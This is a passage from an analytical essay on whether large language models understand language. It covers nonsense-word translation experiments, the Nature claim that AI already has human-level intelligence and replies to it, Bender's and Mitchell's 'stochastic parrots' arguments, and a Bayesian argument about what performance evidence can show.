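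It is therefore usually better to name the ability a model is said to lack than to call the model "just" something. If "just a look-up table" means that the model will fail on new inputs, researchers can try some, and if it means that nothing inside the model tracks the subject, they can look inside. If it means neither, it mostly expresses how impressed the speaker is. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) credits the statistician Cosma Shalizi with a related distinction between comparisons to something simple that make a model seem less impressive and those that make people wonder what else the simple thing can do.

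### Passages made of nonsense words

Gary Lupyan, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google wanted to see how far pattern matching can go when the words themselves carry almost no information. They replaced most of the nouns, verbs and other content words in ordinary passages with random, pronounceable strings. They kept the word order, small words such as "the" and "with", endings such as "-ing" and "-ed", and any numbers. They asked models to translate the result into English. They call the method "Jabberwockifying", after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem.

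One passage explained that federal law in the United States has priority over state law. In the altered version, a "strith phlaint" that conflicts with a "sprarb phlaint" is "whoaped". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered the legal rule almost exactly. The original's example was Massachusetts requiring extra information on hearing-aid labels, but Gemini wrote about cigarette labels in an unnamed state.

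This passage came from a published paper, so the model may have trained on it. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas say that no model ever recovered the hearing aids, which suggests that the models were reconstructing the passage, not retrieving it. But in a harder version, they replaced every content word with "BLANK", and the newer Gemini 3 Pro named Massachusetts. Nothing in the prompt identified the state, so the name probably came from memory, either of the passage or of a real dispute. (The Supreme Court struck down some of Massachusetts's rules on cigarette advertising in 2001 because they conflicted with federal law.)

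They therefore also tried texts that no model could have trained on. One was a sports article that they used on the day ESPN published it. These are some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's translations:

| Original | Altered | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| recorded 88 receptions for 884 yards | dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs | had 88 receptions for 884 yards |
| a one-year extension for $12 million | a stauce-weash thilm for $12 proose | a one-year deal for $12 million |
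| the Steelers | the Ghinch | the Giants |
| seven years of relative mediocrity | phelse weashs of plulk scrowth | earlier seasons of steady growth |
| underpaid on his old contract | phrisped on his scybe thwique | put on waivers |

The model evidently recognized a football story from the numbers and sentence structure, and used what it had learned about football contracts. The last two rows are serious mistakes, because the translation praises years the writer had criticized and says the team gave up its rights to the player. The model recovered the subject and much of the structure better than it recovered the writer's opinion.

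Another passage came from a Reddit post a few days old. Its writer had bought a Dutch breakfast bacon from among the sandwich meats and wanted to know whether it was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 produced a question about whether the seasoning MSG is safe to eat in the United States. When the researchers changed one nonsense word back to "Netherlands", o3 produced a question about whether Dutch smoked beef is safe to eat without cooking, with nearly the same story about the shop, the sandwiches and the label.

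Context can have this effect because weak clues combine. If each clue in a passage fits only one in ten of the possible readings, and the clues are independent, six clues together fit one reading in a million. "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" could mean almost anything on its own. But when the sentence appeared in a longer passage from an unpublished story, also full of nonsense words, a model translated it as "He dragged a spare chair". The original was "He dragged a second chair".

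Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also had a model play *The Gostak*, a 2001 text adventure in which nearly every content word is invented. After ten minutes of play, the model gave definitions that they describe as roughly correct. For example, it defined a "dape" as a valid command after the game rejected several of its commands with "That's not a dape I recognise."

They conclude that pattern matching is an ingredient of intelligence, not an alternative to it. People do something similar when they use the surrounding words to read a blurred one. People also rely on patterns where a rule would work better. Nearly all the adults Lupyan has tested can say what makes a number even, but they often mistake 798 for an odd number. They also say that every three-sided polygon is a triangle, but when picking out pictures of triangles, they tend to leave out those with three unequal sides.

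The evidence is still thin, because the paper consists mostly of chosen examples. It does include a chart of a second model's ratings of how similar the translations were to the originals, for 150 passages of 250 words each. These ratings are a rough measure, and the full results were still to come. The comparison with people is also incomplete. The researchers think people would do worse than the models at this task but don't know why, which is a little hard to reconcile with their view that the process is very human.

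A more fundamental objection is that the model only receives and produces text in this task, and Bender and Koller had already granted that the octopus could be very good at patterns in text. The experiment doesn't show that a model connects the word "chair" with actual chairs. The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models only stitch together sequences from their training data, but they are compatible with the octopus argument.

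*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to press this objection. When people see a wet lawn and infer that it rained, they are reasoning from an effect to its likely cause, which philosophers call abduction. Floridi and colleagues argue that text-only models produce writing that resembles abduction because their training data is full of people's abductions. In their view, the models generate plausible explanations but don't test them against reality. The football translation fits this account well, since the model wrote "Giants" with only general plausibility to support it.

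But a human reader of the altered article couldn't have checked it against reality either. Choosing the reading that best fits a set of clues is a large part of abduction, and o3 changed its reading when it got a better clue. Floridi and colleagues' claim that the process works without reference to a model of the world is also hard to maintain after the research on Othello and on Claude's internal steps. Their point about testing is stronger. They add that a model which checks its answers with the help of other systems "only proves the point", so they would presumably credit Astra's proofs partly to Lean.

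### Whether the models are already intelligent

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, four professors at the University of California San Diego make the much bolder claim that it does (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). According to Erika Johnson's article for the university, they define general intelligence as enough breadth and depth of ability, with people as the standard. Their definition doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike way of thinking or more ability than people have, since no person meets all of those demands.

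They look for evidence in three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation, where their colleagues' Turing-test results are relevant. The next is expert performance, such as winning gold medals in academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They judge that the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that anyone who considers an ordinary person generally intelligent should say the same of these models. They answer the objection that models make things up by noting that people have false memories.

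This is a reasonable way to avoid demanding more of machines than of people, but it gives too little attention to the kinds of mistakes each makes. An olympiad medalist will occasionally misremember a date, but will rarely look for a trick in a question that has none. Claude Opus 4.6 did so with most of the altered riddles. A model's best performances can't show how well it does on other tasks.

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) replied a week later that the argument is circular. He attributes it to functionalism, which he describes as the view that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. He argues that engineers have turned this test into a design goal and so build language models for "the explicit task of deceiving functionalists", which means that passing the test shows only that the engineers succeeded.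 He recommends saying that a model behaves *as if* it knows the law.

The charge of circularity is strong when scores depend on people's impressions, because developers train models on people's ratings. It is weaker when a program checks the result, because a model can be trained for a test and still do the task being tested. Salvaggio largely accepts this for programming, saying that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that codes. He thinks consoling a lonely person is different, because the user may feel better while becoming more isolated, and that seems right.

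He also makes claims that go beyond word choice, writing that the powers people attribute to a model don't come from within it and that it restructures the user's prompt into a response. These claims are hard to reconcile with Astra's Erdős proofs, which were not in the prompt and passed Lean's checks without relying on a reader's generous interpretation.

Another reply, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects more to the commentary's question than to its argument. It points out that the four professors move from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a term with its own history. Someone can accept the professors' definition, and therefore their conclusion, without agreeing that Astra meets the ARC Prize Foundation's standard of learning any skill as efficiently as people do.

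Bender objected to a different part of the commentary, in which Chen and colleagues cite the physicist Stephen Hawking as evidence that intelligence doesn't require a body that can act. Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. In her lecture, Bender calls such comparisons dehumanizing because they liken disabled people to something that is plainly not human. Hawking's case also doesn't show that a mind can develop from text alone, because he had walked, handled objects and talked with people for about two decades before his illness.

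### What "stochastic parrot" was meant to say

The older slogan has become harder to pin down. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* distinguishes seven claims that people use it to make. One is that a model only reproduces the frequencies with which words follow each other, which the post considers refuted. Another is that a model's apparent reasoning will collapse in unfamiliar conditions. Experiments can test this claim, and the post considers it increasingly doubtful. A third is that reasoning is partly a social practice of giving reasons and answering for them. Test scores can't refute this claim because it concerns a model's standing among people. The post objects that critics who lose the argument about one claim can move to another without saying so.

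Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the parrots paper, returned to the phrase "stochastic parrots" in a 2026 essay that the post and its comments quote. She explains that models "parrot smaller spans", chosen according to what is likely to come next, and aren't designed to play back text word for word. She distinguishes language models from the AI systems that companies build around them, which she says are not stochastic parrots. She also presents the phrase as a warning against assuming that fluent language must come from something that thinks as people do.

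The distinction between models and systems narrows the objection considerably, since most people in 2026 use systems with search, tools and other software attached. The significance of the remark about smaller spans depends on how small they are, because everyone who writes parrots other people at the level of single words. The warning about fluency is sound and doesn't depend on either point. According to the post, the phrase probably wasn't originally meant as that warning, though the paper gave a similar one elsewhere.

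Bender has moved further from anything a benchmark could test. In her lecture, she repeats that a language model's only input is form and that the meaning is not in the text. She describes communication as something people do together, each keeping track of what the other has in mind. In discussing dehumanization, she also takes up a question people ask her, "how do I know that you’re not just a stochastic parrot?" She starts from the principle that all people equally have an inner life and a point of view, and doesn't treat this as a hypothesis to test.

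*Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), an encyclopedia-style article, calls human intelligence an "ill-defined concept" with roots in race science and says that "artificial intelligence" has always been a marketing term. On that view, the question in *Nature* has no good answer, because its main word has no clear meaning. Bender still asks empirical questions about particular products, such as whether the input contains enough information to produce accurate output. The article also says that programs for folding proteins, playing chess and translating are separate systems, each built for its purpose. This is true of her examples, but a single language model now translates, writes code and does mathematics, so the impression of generality isn't only marketing.

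In 2020, Bender treated the claim at least partly as a hypothesis, with predictions about bears and sums. In the 2026 lecture, she defends it mainly as a view about what communication is and how people should regard one another. Someone may hold that view for good reasons, but how well models perform can't confirm or refute it.

### Models as cultural technologies

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that large models are cultural and social technologies. As Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas summarize it, the models have more in common with card catalogs than with a true intelligence. A catalog gives readers access to what other people have written, and it would be odd to ask whether it understands the books.

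Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas answer that language models can diagnose a patient or translate a sentence, which a catalog can't do. This is a good objection to the comparison but a weaker one to the view behind it. A technology can be very capable and still get most of its abilities from other people's writing, as this one does. When Astra combined ideas from two earlier papers, it used a culture that mathematicians had built. If the view means that models can return only what people have put in, it repeats the recall claim and has the same problems. If it is instead advice about where to look for a model's effects, such as who gains and who loses when knowledge becomes easier to reach, it doesn't conflict with anything a model might do.

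### What the disagreement is about

Suppose that A, on the island with her sticks, asks a 2026 chatbot about the bear, and its advice works 95 times out of 100. Chen and colleagues would count this as evidence of intelligence, as they would for a person. Salvaggio would say that the chatbot behaved as if it understood. Bender could say that it had no intent to communicate and that A did the interpreting. Farrell and colleagues could say that A had benefited from what other people had written about sticks and bears. All of them could accept this success rate and expect it to continue, so their disagreement in this case is about what to call "understanding".

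The two sides also disagree about facts. Researchers can examine a model's activations for anything like a model of the world, compare its scores on reworded problems to see whether its skill survives, and search records to see whether a proof was in the prompt, in the literature or in neither. People often argue about the definition when they could be checking one of these facts.

The price of making the claim compatible with any performance is that no performance can support it. Let U stand for "the model understands", ¬U for "it doesn't", and e for some test result. Bayes' rule, written as odds, is

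P(U | e) / P(¬U | e) = [P(e | U) / P(e | ¬U)] × [P(U) / P(¬U)]

The first bracket compares how likely the result is with and without understanding. If a system without understanding could do exactly as well as one with it, the two probabilities are equal, so the bracket is 1 and the result is not evidence either way. Someone who holds the claim in this form can dismiss Astra's proofs, but can't use the miscounted kiwis as evidence. Critics who cite failures assume that understanding affects performance, so they have to count the successes too.

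In this form, the claim also no longer fits the comparison to a card trick. A spectator who believes in a magician's powers will make false predictions, for example that he could read the cards in a casino. But someone who believes that a model understands can make the same predictions as a skeptic, if both agree about what it can do. The claim then gives no reason to expect a plateau or to trust a model less with a task it does reliably. It also gives no reason to worry less about a dangerous model, because a program that breaks into a hospital's computers does the same damage whether or not it understands what a hospital is.

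The claim can still matter for questions that aren't about performance. A doctor can be sued or lose her license over a diagnosis, and she can be ashamed of a mistake. A person who believes that a chatbot cares about them may be wrong even if every message is kind and sensible. For these questions it is reasonable to ask for more than a good score, but "responsibility" or "concern" would describe what is missing more clearly than "understanding" does.
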